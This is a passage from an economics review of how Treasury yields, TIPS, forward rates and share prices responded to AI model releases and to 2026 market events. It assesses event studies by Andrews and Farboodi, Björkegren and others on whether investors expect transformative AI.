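The natural rate must therefore have risen on other days by more than its total increase, to offset the falls around AI releases and Fed meetings. Christensen and Rudebusch call this a puzzle. They suggest looking at global causes, such as Asian exporters and oil producers buying fewer Western assets.

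### What three-day windows can miss

A rise of 116 basis points over four or five years is only about half a basis point a week. If investors learned about AI gradually, from earnings calls, rumours and their own use of chatbots, no event study would detect the effect, as Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge. But gradual learning should have continued as AI spread, and their estimates of the natural rate rose mainly between 2021 and 2023. Gradual learning therefore fits the later years poorly, unless something else was pushing the natural rate down.

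The list of AI events is also narrow. It omits chipmakers' sales forecasts, announcements of data centre spending and Chinese models. The study therefore tests how investors responded to better AI models, but hardly tests how they responded to the cost of building them.

The estimates cover short-term rates five to ten years ahead, or 2030 to 2035 for an investor in 2025. A belief that growth would take off in 2045 would not show up in them. The data also end in September 2025, before the latest rise in yields and before most of the borrowing for AI.

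### Government deficits and technology companies' borrowing

In 2026 the federal government expected to borrow about $1.9 trillion, or 6% of GDP. Wolfers (2026), in *Three Borrowers Walk Into The Bond Market*, calls this the largest deficit since the Second World War outside a war or a recession. He also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had accounted for $500 billion of new debt in 2026, about a quarter of what the government expected to borrow.

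Only something that changed can explain a rise in yields. The deficit was already large in 2023, and Wolfers argues that investors have only now realised that politicians don't intend to reduce it. That could be true, but it is hard to test. Technology companies' borrowing did increase. Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, twice as much as in the whole of 2025.

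In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) doubts that this is enough to matter. He compares how much companies and the government spend beyond their income. Companies' gap is far below its level in the internet boom, while the government's is large by historical standards. This gap is a better measure than bond sales because it also counts data centres that companies pay for out of profits and subtracts what other companies save. But even a moderate increase in companies' demand for savings can raise interest rates if the government is already taking so much.

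A Treasury announcement on 19 August was a small test of whether the supply of long-term bonds affects yields. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds and issue more short-term debt instead. According to TipsWatch, the extra purchases came to about $2 billion a week, and 30-year yields briefly fell by about nine basis points before recovering part of the drop the next morning. Investors respond to news about bond supply, whether from the government or from Meta, but these purchases were too small to change yields for long.

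Both kinds of borrowing explain real yields in 2026 better than they explain the earlier rise. Between 2021 and 2023 the Fed raised its policy rate to fight inflation and stopped buying bonds. Part of the increase in yields was a recovery from their unusually low levels during the pandemic.

### Stronger growth, war and oil

*Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually* (Klein, 2026) argues that yields were too low before and are now returning to normal. American incomes and spending were growing by about 7% a year in dollar terms, so a 5% yield was not high. Klein thinks that pandemic aid repaired households' and companies' finances, and that rearmament, new factories and new energy infrastructure then increased the demand for capital, with the data centre boom adding to it.

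This explanation doesn't depend on a belief in transformative AI. Much of the 7% is inflation, and one investor quoted by Robertson put growth at an ordinary 1.5% to 2%. Klein himself sees no sign yet of faster productivity growth like that of 1997 to 2004, and argues that US rates would probably have to rise further if productivity growth did speed up that way.

The war with Iran may explain much of the rise since the spring. The 30-year nominal yield hit its low for the year, 4.632%, on 27 February, shortly before the war began, then rose by just over a percentage point to its October peak. An oil shock should raise expected inflation first, yet long-term breakeven inflation hardly moved. The war could still have raised real yields if investors expected the Fed to respond to higher prices by raising rates, as they did. After Fed chair Kevin Warsh spoke about inflation in late August, the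 market-implied odds of a September increase rose from 35% to 62%, according to Klein.

Yields since then fit the same explanation. Between 31 July and 2 December, the two-year Treasury yield rose from 4.28% to 4.86%, nearly twice as much as the 10-year yield. Two-year yields depend mainly on what investors expect the Fed to do soon.

### Borrowing now and growth decades away

AI can raise yields in two ways. Companies building data centres compete for savings today, while investors who expect explosive growth in the 2040s would demand higher yields even if nobody were building data centres yet.

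AI borrowing and expectations of faster growth should affect different maturities. Suppose AI borrowing raises real short-term rates by one percentage point for five years and then stops. The 10-year yield rises by 0.5 points and the 30-year yield by less than 0.2. If investors instead expect growth to take off after fifteen years, the 10-year yield stays the same and the 30-year yield rises.

Official data allow a rough check for the summer of 2026. The 10-year real yield rose from 2.04% in May to 2.64% in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). In its companion series, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), the real yield rose from 2.50% to 2.92%. The implied real rate for the second decade is therefore about

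(20 × 2.50 − 10 × 2.04) / 10 = 2.96% in May

(20 × 2.92 − 10 × 2.64) / 10 = 3.20% in September

Over the summer, the real rate for the coming ten years rose by 0.6 percentage points, while the rate for the following ten rose by only 0.24. So most of the rise came from something investors expected to matter before 2036. Borrowing, war, the Fed or a belief that transformative AI will arrive in the early 2030s could each explain that, but a new belief about the 2040s could not.

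Over the whole period since January 2020, however, the 30-year real yield rose slightly more than the 10-year yield, so implied rates for the distant future rose at least as much as those for the near future. A growing belief in transformative AI would produce this pattern, but so would a larger term premium. Even if fear or hope of transformative AI caused the entire rise of about 1.4 percentage points since ChatGPT's release, the simple formula for a payment that becomes worthless gives a probability of about 35% that such AI arrives within thirty years. The probability would be lower if deficits, war and ordinary AI borrowing caused some of the rise, unless other forces such as population ageing were holding yields down.

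### The AI scare of October 2026

On 15 October, two inflation reports came in higher than expected, which would normally raise yields. Instead, the 30-year Treasury yield fell by 0.097 percentage points to 5.427%, its largest one-day fall in a year, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.427%* (2026). Over five days it fell by 0.23 points.

*AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributes the fall in yields to doubts about whether the AI boom could last. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar that week. The research firm Gartner had estimated that data centre operators would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by 2030 to earn a healthy return, but projected only $3.6 trillion. If AI companies could no longer borrow cheaply, they would build less and the economy would grow more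 slowly. Yardeni sees this as support for the view that strong growth in dollar terms had caused much of the earlier rise in yields.

MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear than the AI* (2026) gives a simpler reason: AI shares were falling sharply, and frightened investors bought Treasury bonds for safety. A crash in any large industry could have had the same effect.

Two-year yields fell only slightly on 15 October. If investors had feared an imminent slump, they would have expected the Fed to cut rates, and two-year yields should have fallen more, though the inflation reports were pushing them up. The larger fall at long maturities fits a flight to safety, or an expectation that AI companies would sell fewer long-term bonds. It could also mean that investors had lowered their expectations for growth in the distant future, but a fall in the price of CoreWeave's bonds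 is weak evidence about growth that far ahead.

### The sell-off after the November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and AI shares fell as investors worried about tighter regulation and fewer permits for data centres. Brooks called this a "natural experiment", because long-term yields should have fallen too if AI had been pushing them up.

Brooks notes that 2-year and 10-year yields fell that week, but the forward rate for a 10-year loan starting in ten years didn't. The 2-year yield then rose by five basis points after Friday's employment report showed 165,000 new jobs, when forecasters had expected 70,000. Brooks argues that if investors thought American growth depended on AI, good news about jobs should have moved yields less than usual in a week when AI was in trouble, and he considers five basis points more than that. He concludes that yields are high because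 of mounting fiscal stress.

The experiment did not isolate AI. IBTimes UK's *US Treasuries Advance as Democrat Blue Wave Spurs Talk* (2026) reported that investors were betting on lower government spending as well as tighter AI rules. If they expected smaller deficits, the fiscal risk premium should also have fallen, so the unchanged forward rate counts against Brooks's explanation as much as against AI. His explanation could still hold if investors expected gridlock to leave the deficit unchanged. *Bond market bounces as investors flee to safety* (Pringle, 2026) described concerns of that kind, along with demand for safe assets, which would have lowered yields for a separate reason.

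The forward rate is also a poor test of AI borrowing, because the rate on a loan that starts in 2036 is weak evidence about competition for savings in 2027. That competition should affect the 2-year and 10-year yields, which did fall. Brooks's test is more informative about beliefs in distant growth. But new rules for American data centres would delay transformative AI by a few years at most, so an investor who expected it in the 2040s would have had little reason to change their mind.

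One week is also a very short sample. The 30-year yield ended that week about five basis points lower than the week before. The following week it rose 22 basis points to 5.480%, the largest weekly rise since April 2025, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026). MarketWatch attributed the rise to fear that the Fed would raise rates. Then technology shares had their worst week since 2020, and the 30-year yield fell for six trading days in a row, to 5.295% on 23 November, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Someone who had chosen the week technology shares fell as the experiment would have reached the opposite conclusion from Brooks.

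Yields tended to fall when AI companies were in trouble, but they also fell around the release of better AI models. These patterns are compatible if they involve different kinds of news. A crash in AI shares leads investors to buy safe bonds and reduces expected borrowing, while a new model changes what investors think the technology can do. Only the response to new models is direct evidence of whether investors expect transformative AI, and the consumption-smoothing theory predicts that yields should rise in response.

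## Measuring how bonds react when new AI models are released

Long-term bond yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models. Consumption smoothing implies that yields should rise if a release makes investors expect an AI boom or extinction sooner. Most of the evidence comes from Andrews and Farboodi, who have revised their study several times since July 2025. They measure how much yields change around each release and average the changes, so that unrelated news should mostly cancel out.

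Unrelated news cancels out only over many events. Suppose a yield typically moves by 6 basis points a day. Over 30 trading days it would typically move by about 33 basis points. The average over 30 separate periods of that length would be off by about 6 basis points through chance, so an effect of ten basis points would be barely detectable.

### Thirty releases with overlapping windows

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 release dates of major AI models, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The models come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, the four labs that most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Andrews and Farboodi prefer releases to events such as earnings reports because releases mainly reveal what AI can do, not how much money a company makes. They look at windows of 15 and 30 trading days (about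 three and six weeks) on either side of each release, because some outsiders see new models early and investors may need time to understand them.

Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so many windows overlap. A simple average would count the same fall in yields several times. The study therefore uses a regression, which estimates a separate effect for each day relative to a release. On 24 February 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was three trading days away. Leaving out other nearby releases, the regression treats that day's change in the yield as

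change = α₀ + α₋₃ + other news

where α₀ is the typical effect on the day of a release and α₋₃ the typical effect three days before one. Adding up all the daily effects from the start of the window to the end gives the total change around a typical release. This separates overlapping releases properly only if they all have the same effect and the effects simply add up, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

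### Could the fall be chance?

In the simple averages, yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Andrews and Farboodi use two tests to find out how often chance would produce such a pattern.

The permutation test repeats the regression 5,000 times, each time replacing the real release dates with random ones but keeping the number in each year the same. If few of the random sets produce a change as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes that labs choose their release dates independently of each other, but a lab may hurry to release a model after a rival does.

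The time-shift test keeps the real release dates, including their clusters, and moves the whole yield series forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It assumes yields behave similarly throughout the period. It also needs 199 days of data after the last release, so it leaves out the eight dates after 7 July 2025.

Both tests give a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The p-values in the table are corrected because the study looks at many maturities, any of which could show a fall by luck. "Faster" means that forecasts of AI progress moved earlier around the release, and "slower" means that they moved later.

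| Releases | Test | 15-day windows | 30-day windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 faster | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 slower | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases, only one of the four results has a p-value below 0.05, and it does not come from the 30-day windows, which Andrews and Farboodi say they prefer. If there is no reason to favour either window, doubling each test's smaller p-value accounts for testing two windows. This gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test, so the evidence for an overall fall is suggestive at best. The evidence is stronger for the 17 faster releases, with doubled p-values of 0.014 and 0.06.

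### Good and bad news about AI progress

Yields might have fallen because the new models disappointed investors. To check this, the study uses a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will arrive, meaning a single system that can pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. If the median forecast moved earlier around a release, the study counts it as good news about the rate of progress.

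Yields fell mainly around the good news, so disappointment is an unlikely explanation. But a significant result for 17 releases and an insignificant one for 13 others don't prove that the two groups differ. A more direct test compares each forecast revision with the change in yields. In the 15-day windows, yields tended to fall more when forecasts shifted further toward an earlier date, with a rank correlation of 0.50 for ten-year Treasury bonds and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS. The corrected p-value is 0.003. In the 30-day windows, the correlations drop to 0.15 and 0.22, and the p-value rises to 0.441.

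If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields didn't rise around the slower releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases contained some good news. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the slower releases and 1.3 points around the faster ones. This evidence is thin because the probability was already above 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further, so the averages depend almost entirely on a few early releases.

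### Extinction can't be the whole explanation

A lower chance of extinction, or of abundance so great that nobody needs money, would reduce yields without changing the relative price of two assets that pay on the same date. Andrews and Farboodi therefore track the price of ordinary Treasury bonds relative to that of TIPS with the same maturity:

price of Treasury bond / price of TIPS = ((1 + Treasury yield) / (1 + TIPS yield))^(−h)

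where h is the number of years to maturity. Suppose the 20-year Treasury yield falls by 15 basis points and the 20-year TIPS yield by 10. The extra five basis points a year, over twenty years, raise the ratio by about 1%. If only the chance of extinction had changed, both yields would have fallen equally and the ratio would have stayed the same.

The ratio hardly moved at short maturities but rose at long ones, and the rise is at least marginally significant at maturities of nine years or more. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that a change in the chance of extinction or limitless abundance can't be the only cause. Investors may also have come to expect lower inflation in the long run.

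The test doesn't rule out a change in fear of extinction as a partial cause, or even the main one. In the example, the ten basis points common to both yields could come entirely from less fear of extinction. The ratio would also rise if TIPS became harder to trade, even if nobody's beliefs about inflation or AI changed.

### What investors would have to believe

To infer beliefs from the fall, Andrews and Farboodi use forward rates that start ten years ahead, by which time they assume AI has begun to affect growth. In their model, changes in expected growth or in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome shift all these rates equally, while changes in uncertainty about growth move some of them more than others.

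Compared with ordinary dates, forward rates fell by 0.098 percentage points per release. Their slope across maturities hardly changed, so uncertainty seems to have played little part. With a risk aversion coefficient of 2, the fall corresponds to a drop of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth. If growth expectations didn't change, it corresponds to a drop of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance.

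Over 30 releases, these changes add up to a fall of 1.47 points in growth or 2.93 points in yearly risk. Andrews and Farboodi find such large changes surprising and doubt the model's assumptions, especially that people can insure against every risk. The totals are hard to believe, since losing 1.47 points would eliminate most of the roughly 2% growth Americans are used to. Yearly risk could fall by 2.93 points only if investors saw at least that much risk to begin with, or about a 59% chance within thirty years. Since the 30-year real yield was 1.6% in November 2022, the baseline rate without that risk would have had to be about −1.3%.

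Part of the problem is that the belief calculation counts many of the same falls several times. It averages whole 30-day windows instead of using the regression. Thirty such windows contain 1,800 daily changes, but the period had fewer than 800 trading days. The estimate per release is less affected, but it could still be too high if a few large falls happened where many windows overlap.

Changes in beliefs about the distant future also don't explain the pattern across maturities well. Around the faster releases, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities, but news about growth in the 2040s should barely affect a two-year real yield. Something else probably contributed to the fall, even if beliefs about AI explain the decline in long-maturity yields.

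### Government default, corporate bonds and shares

Yields could also have fallen because wage earners wanted safe assets, because rich people saved their gains, or because investors thought faster growth would make government debt safer. The study has evidence mainly on the last explanation.

If a lower risk of default had reduced five-year Treasury yields by ten basis points, five-year insurance against a US default should have become cheaper by about as much. The price of this insurance behaved much as it did around random dates, apart from some unusual movements early in the windows of the faster releases. Safer government debt should also have widened the gap between corporate and Treasury yields. The gap narrowed slightly around the faster releases, though not significantly, and widened significantly only around the slower ones. Andrews and Farboodi warn that AI news might also change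 the risk of lending to companies, which would make the gap harder to interpret.

This is evidence against a lower risk of outright default, but weaker evidence against the fiscal explanation as a whole. Lustig, Kung and Paron attribute the fall in yields to lower expected inflation, a lower term premium and a higher convenience yield, and default insurance does not directly cover any of these. They also find that the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 6.6 basis points in three-day windows around 17 model releases from the 2025 version of the study, and that breakeven inflation and the term premium also fell. This fits the fiscal explanation, but breakeven inflation would also fall if investors expected AI to make goods cheaper.

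Share prices reacted little. The S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved as they did around random dates, for both faster and slower releases. Investors may still have learned something, because the effect of lower interest rates on share prices would be hard to see. A share that pays $5 next year, with payments growing by 2% a year, is worth $100 at a discount rate of 7% and $102 at 6.9%. The S&P 500 often moves several times that much in twelve weeks. But if a release had greatly changed expectations of demand for AI chips, Nvidia's share price should have moved more than usual.

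### Why the 2025 versions seemed to show disbelief

| Version | Releases | Typical fall in long-term yields | Implied fall in yearly chance of an extreme outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15 dates, 2023–24 | More than 12 basis points (mean) | 0.132 points |
| September 2025 | 15 dates, 2023–24 | More than 10 basis points for most series (median) | 0.208 points |
| July 2026 | 30 dates, 2022–25 | More than 10 basis points at some maturities (mean) | 0.098 points |

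In the abstract of the first version of *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) wrote that recent models "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. They had accidentally calculated the 0.132 in the table from a longer sample. In the September version, they corrected it to 0.208 and dropped the word "pessimism", but still interpreted the fall as lower expected growth or a lower chance of extreme outcomes.

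Many readers took this as evidence that investors didn't believe in transformative AI. Marginal Revolution answered the question in the paper's title with "No" and printed Andrews and Farboodi's abstract below. The trade publication Risk.net titled its report *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom*. Yields had fallen, so bond prices had risen, but an MIT Sloan article said that prices had fallen and that this could mean investors didn't expect AI to help consumption grow.

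Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that bond yields changed systematically when new AI models were released. Investors who thought AI irrelevant to the economy would have had no reason to buy bonds at those times. In *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, their article for the public, they called the results "striking" because yields fell instead of rising.

The September version contained one result that supports the sceptics. Andrews and Farboodi had expected unusually large changes in yields around releases, in either direction, but only the direction of the changes was unusual, not their size. If investors had learned a lot about the economy's future from each model, yields should have moved more than usual. In 2024 alone, the fall was no longer significant by the end of the window.

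The 2026 version has twice as many dates but leaves out DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that was in the earlier sample. It uses the regression and the time-shift test, and separates good news from bad. It concludes only that investors may take transformative AI seriously, and that the data can't be used to tell whether they expect more growth or less.

Some release dates changed too. The September 2025 version lists Google's Gemini 2.0 under 11 December 2024, and the 2026 version lists Gemini 2.0 Flash under 30 January 2025. OpenAI's o1 moved from December to the September preview, and xAI's Grok 1.5 moved from March to May. Each date is defensible, but choosing one takes judgment, and a shift of seven weeks or more puts a release in an almost entirely different window.

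### Open and closed models

The labs in the 2026 version mostly keep their flagship models closed, so customers can use them only through the company. Other labs publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compares 24 closed models with 23 open ones released between November 2022 and August 2025. The open models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and several from DeepSeek and the French lab Mistral.

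The 30-year Treasury yield was 17.6 basis points lower, relative to the trend, fifteen trading days after the release of a closed model than fifteen days before it, and 12.8 basis points higher after the release of an open one. The difference is highly significant, and the two effects roughly cancel when Björkegren combines all 47 models. TIPS yields show the same pattern, but the gap is about half as large.

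One possible reason is that open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, so more of them borrow to invest. Investors might also expect the gains from open models to spread more widely, or think that open models make a catastrophe more likely. Björkegren doesn't choose between these explanations, and the data don't directly support any of them.

The fall around closed releases is more reliable than the rise around open ones, which is often hard to distinguish from the trend, for example when Björkegren uses only the releases of 2023 and 2024 or controls for other economic news. Open models also tend to be less capable, and many are Chinese, but neither capability nor country of origin explains the difference. It also did not matter whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later, which fits poorly with the split between faster and slower releases in the 2026 study.

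Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample. Yields still fell around the faster releases, but less significantly. Their list has no models from Alibaba or Mistral, so this is only a partial check of Björkegren's result.

The size of the estimated effects is another reason for caution. Taken literally, the estimates imply that 24 closed releases lowered the 30-year yield by a total of 4.2 percentage points, even though the yield rose over the period. The open releases would have added back 2.9 points, and the upward trend in the regression accounts for most of the remaining difference. AI releases are unlikely to have moved the 30-year yield by several points in each direction with hardly any bond traders noticing. More likely, the estimates are too large or other news coincided with the releases.

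### Early leaks

Most of the fall in yields happened before the models came out. Björkegren's estimate for closed models is a fall of 17.6 basis points, of which 12.2 came before release day, 1.2 on the day itself and the rest afterwards. Leaks could explain some of the fall before release. The AI evaluator METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week early, and government institutes in Britain and the United States tested o1 before it came out.

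Other prices can help date a leak. On the prediction market Polymarket, the prices of bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 began to move on 3 August 2025, four days before the release. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, yields start to fall earlier, ten to fifteen trading days before a typical release. If nothing else suggests that investors knew about a model by then, the early fall probably has another cause. But rumours about a model's abilities can circulate for months and are harder to date.

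If news of a model leaks before the window opens, the measured effect is smaller. Investors can also react late. Nvidia's shares plunged on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, the model that commentators blamed for the fall. A window of a day or two would have missed the fall, but a longer window includes more unrelated news.

### Few events, close together

With so few events, one unusual date can strongly affect the average. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before the release of GPT-4 and the first Claude model, and frightened investors bought Treasury bonds. If a yield fell by 60 basis points around the release for reasons unrelated to AI, that alone would move the average over 30 dates by two basis points.

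A good check is to leave out a few dates at a time and see whether the result holds. In the 2026 study, yields still fall around the faster releases when any one, two or three dates are left out, but leaving out some combinations of two or three makes the fall statistically insignificant. Yields also fall around the faster releases in each period analysed separately (up to the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025), though 2024 has only three such releases.

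Clustering further reduces the independent evidence. With 15-day windows, the 16 release dates in 2025 form only about four separate stretches. The first runs from January to June and contains eight releases, as well as the turmoil over tariffs in April. The time-shift test, which preserves the clusters, gives a weaker result than the other test for the faster releases in both windows, partly because it uses fewer of those releases.

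Labs might also time their releases around events that move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the permutation test, drawing random dates only from Fed meetings, inflation and employment reports, retail sales reports, Treasury auctions or technology conferences. The fall around faster releases remained significant at long maturities, both in these tests and when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. These checks make a simple coincidence with the economic calendar unlikely, but they can't account for every piece of news.

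### Releases that investors expected

Prices should react only to surprises. If investors expect a new model to be excellent and it is only very good, its release is bad news about AI, even if the model is the best in the world. Without a measure of expectations, researchers running an event study can't tell whether a release was good or bad news. The Metaculus forecasts help, but forecasters on the site may respond more slowly than bond traders, and other AI news can move their forecasts in the same weeks.

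Whether a model release appears to shorten AGI timelines also depends on the forecasting question. In the September 2025 version, forecasts for "weakly general" AI moved earlier around a typical release, while forecasts for a more demanding kind of general AI showed no clear change.

Surprises should also average out over time, unless investors keep making the same mistake. If yields kept falling around releases for three years, AI news must have kept surprising investors in the same direction. This is plausible, since most forecasters underestimated AI progress for much of that period. But traders who noticed the pattern could have profited by buying long-term bonds before expected releases, and their purchases should have weakened the pattern after the study appeared in July 2025. Researchers can test whether the pattern holds for models released since December 2025, provided they choose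 which release dates to include before looking at the yields.

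## Reading AI expectations from share prices and options

Treasury yields fell around good news about AI, but that can't show whether investors expect more growth or less. Share prices are more directly linked to AI, because shareholders in AI companies gain if customers pay for the technology. But it is hard to tell how much of a share price comes from expected AI profits, and whether large profits for a few companies would mean rapid growth for the whole economy.

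### Working back from a price to profits

Take a company worth $5 trillion whose shareholders want a return of 10% a year. If it pays no dividends, it has to be worth 5 × 1.1⁵ = $8.05 trillion after five years. If its shares then sell for 25 times yearly profits, those profits must be

$8.05 trillion / 25 = $322 billion a year

Nvidia reached a value of $5 trillion in October 2025. By mid-2026, its revenue was running at about $326 billion a year. If it keeps 55% of revenue as profit, it needs about 80% more revenue than that to justify the October price. AI shares have moved a lot since, and fell after the US midterm elections of November 2026. At any price, the same assumptions require about $64 billion of yearly profit for each $1 trillion of value.

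OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in a share sale that same month. If investors want a return of 10% a year, that valuation implies a yearly profit of $32 billion after five years. They probably want more from a company that was still losing money, and at 20% a year the required profit is $50 billion. OpenAI would also have to earn more if it sold new shares to pay for data centres, because the profit would be split among more owners.

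These profits are enormous for single companies but small compared with world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. Nvidia's $322 billion would be less than 0.3% of that. If the world economy grew by 30% in one year, it would add about $36 trillion of output, more than a hundred times as much. Investors can therefore justify Nvidia's share price without expecting transformative AI.

The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. The required profit of $322 billion rises to $537 billion if the shares sell for only 15 times profits after five years, and falls to $281 billion if shareholders accept a return of 7% a year.

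A share price also reflects an average over possible futures, and very different beliefs can produce the same average. Investors might be fairly sure of profits of about $320 billion, or they might see a 95% chance of $200 billion and a 5% chance of $2.6 trillion. If they discount all these profits at the same rate, the share price is the same in both cases, even though they take an extreme outcome seriously only in the second.

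### The case against share prices

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish think it is futile to infer AI timelines from share prices. Their main reason is that extinction would make shares worthless, so fear of it could cancel out hopes of a boom. Halperin repeated this point in the Mercatus Center interview. He also estimated that the average payment to shareholders is 10 or 20 years away, so the problem isn't that they look only at next year's profits.

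AI companies might also not keep the gains. Chow and colleagues mention that OpenAI had capped its investors' profits and that governments might nationalise a company with transformative AI. OpenAI dropped its cap in October 2025, but nationalisation is still possible. Competition could have the same effect. If several companies sell equally good AI, prices fall towards the cost of running it, and customers get most of the benefit. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* predicts huge windfalls for makers of scarce AGI inputs, but adds that competitors using AGI might eventually compete these away.

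Nobody knows which companies will gain most from AGI, and they may not be listed on a stock exchange. When Chow and colleagues wrote their essay, investors who expected OpenAI to build transformative AI within a year couldn't have bought its shares on the open market, so their belief might not have affected any share index. The winners are hard to identify even among listed companies. For example, AI that can do all white-collar work can also design chips, which would threaten Nvidia, a chip designer, more than TSMC, a chip manufacturer.

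The last objection concerns interest rates. Higher growth raises future profits, but it also raises the rate at which investors discount them. Suppose all companies' dividends grow at the same rate g as consumption, and ignore risk. Using the interest rate formula, the price of the whole share market is then

price / next year's dividends = 1 / (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

where ρ is impatience and γ is the number of points by which the interest rate rises for each extra point of growth. With ρ at 3%, a rise in growth from 2% to 4% has these effects:

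| γ | Price at 2% growth | Price at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 times dividends | 100 times dividends |
| 1 | 33 times dividends | 33 times dividends |
| 2 | 20 times dividends | 14 times dividends |

Faster growth therefore lowers share prices relative to dividends when γ is above 1, meaning that the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is below 1 and people dislike shifting their spending between years. Chow and colleagues state this condition backwards in both the essay and the 2023 paper. The paper's example, in which an elasticity of 0.1 makes share prices fall sharply, fits the corrected condition. Economists disagree about whether the elasticity is above or below 1 in reality, so the direction of the effect on the whole market is uncertain.

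Some commenters thought the essay went too far. One agreed with most of its arguments but thought chipmakers' shares were still informative. The large chipmakers are listed, private rivals can't easily displace them, and their shares have tended to rise with expected demand for computer hardware. The commenter also noted that Nvidia's shares had gained about 161% in less than a year, almost exactly the return Chow and colleagues had estimated for their bet on higher interest rates.

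Another commenter argued that investors could bet on OpenAI through Microsoft, which was about to invest $10 billion in it. According to rumours, Microsoft could receive at most $105 billion in return. The commenter multiplied this by ten, because Microsoft was worth about ten times its yearly revenue, and concluded that success at OpenAI could add $1 trillion, or 60%, to Microsoft's value. But as someone else noted, that multiple applies to revenue that recurs every year. If the $105 billion came in over ten years, the same method would add only about 6%. Microsoft's shares rose by about 1% when it announced the deal, but that is an ordinary daily movement, and investors already expected the news.

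Chipmakers' share prices are good evidence about expected demand for chips but poor evidence about AGI. When Nvidia was worth $400 billion, a commenter on Chow and colleagues' essay pointed out that nobody knows what the company would be worth if investors had ruled out an AI boom. The baseline for bond yields is also unknown, but decades of real yields give some idea of what is normal. Nvidia has no comparable record because its main product hardly had a market ten years ago.

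### Comparing companies with each other

Comparing two groups of shares removes part of the interest rate problem. Suppose two companies each pay $5 next year, with payments growing by 2% a year, and investors discount both at 7%. Each is worth $100. Investors then start to expect AI to raise one company's growth to 5% and lower the other's to 1%, and they raise their discount rate to 9%. The first company is now worth $125 and the second $62.50. An index of the two would fall by about 6%, which would look like mild pessimism, even though the first company is now worth twice as much as the second.

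The ratio depends partly on the discount rate. If the rate had stayed at 7%, the first company would have been worth three times as much as the second, because more of its value comes from distant payments. Andrews and Farboodi's result that the chance of extinction doesn't affect a price ratio holds only for assets that pay on the same date, but shares pay over many years.

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, used relative share prices to study the release of ChatGPT. They treated each job as a bundle of tasks, used an AI model to judge which tasks generative AI could help with, and combined the results into an exposure score for each occupation and then for each company's workforce. They calculated the return from buying shares in the most exposed companies and selling short those in the least exposed, a portfolio they call "Artificial Minus Human".

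This portfolio gained 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The gain was 0.44% a day in an earlier version, *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024). It was larger among companies with more of their own data, and was distinct from any effect of AI on companies' products. Eisfeldt and colleagues also looked at whether the exposed tasks were central or supplementary to workers' jobs, and at hiring and profits after the release. They conclude that the results support the view that technology is substituting for labour.

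Investors seem to have worked out quickly which companies might save on wages, even though they were slow to see how much Nvidia would earn. But the 5% gain is small compared with what transformative AI would do. If a company spends $3 on wages for every $1 of profit, a permanent saving of less than 2% of its wage bill raises its profits by 5%. The gain might also be a transfer from workers to shareholders, with little extra growth. The estimate also comes from a single event, so other news in those two weeks could have contributed.

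Exposure is also only the first step towards an economic effect. In a talk that the Atlanta Fed (2026) published, Schubert distinguished it from adoption, which takes time, and from the value companies get from the technology. A company can have many tasks that AI could do and still gain nothing because its competitors have the same opportunity and cut their prices.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured exposure from share prices instead of tasks. They built a weekly measure of growth in AI use from data on 380 trillion tokens (the units of text that language models process), then estimated how strongly each company's shares tended to move with it. The data came from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of worldwide use.

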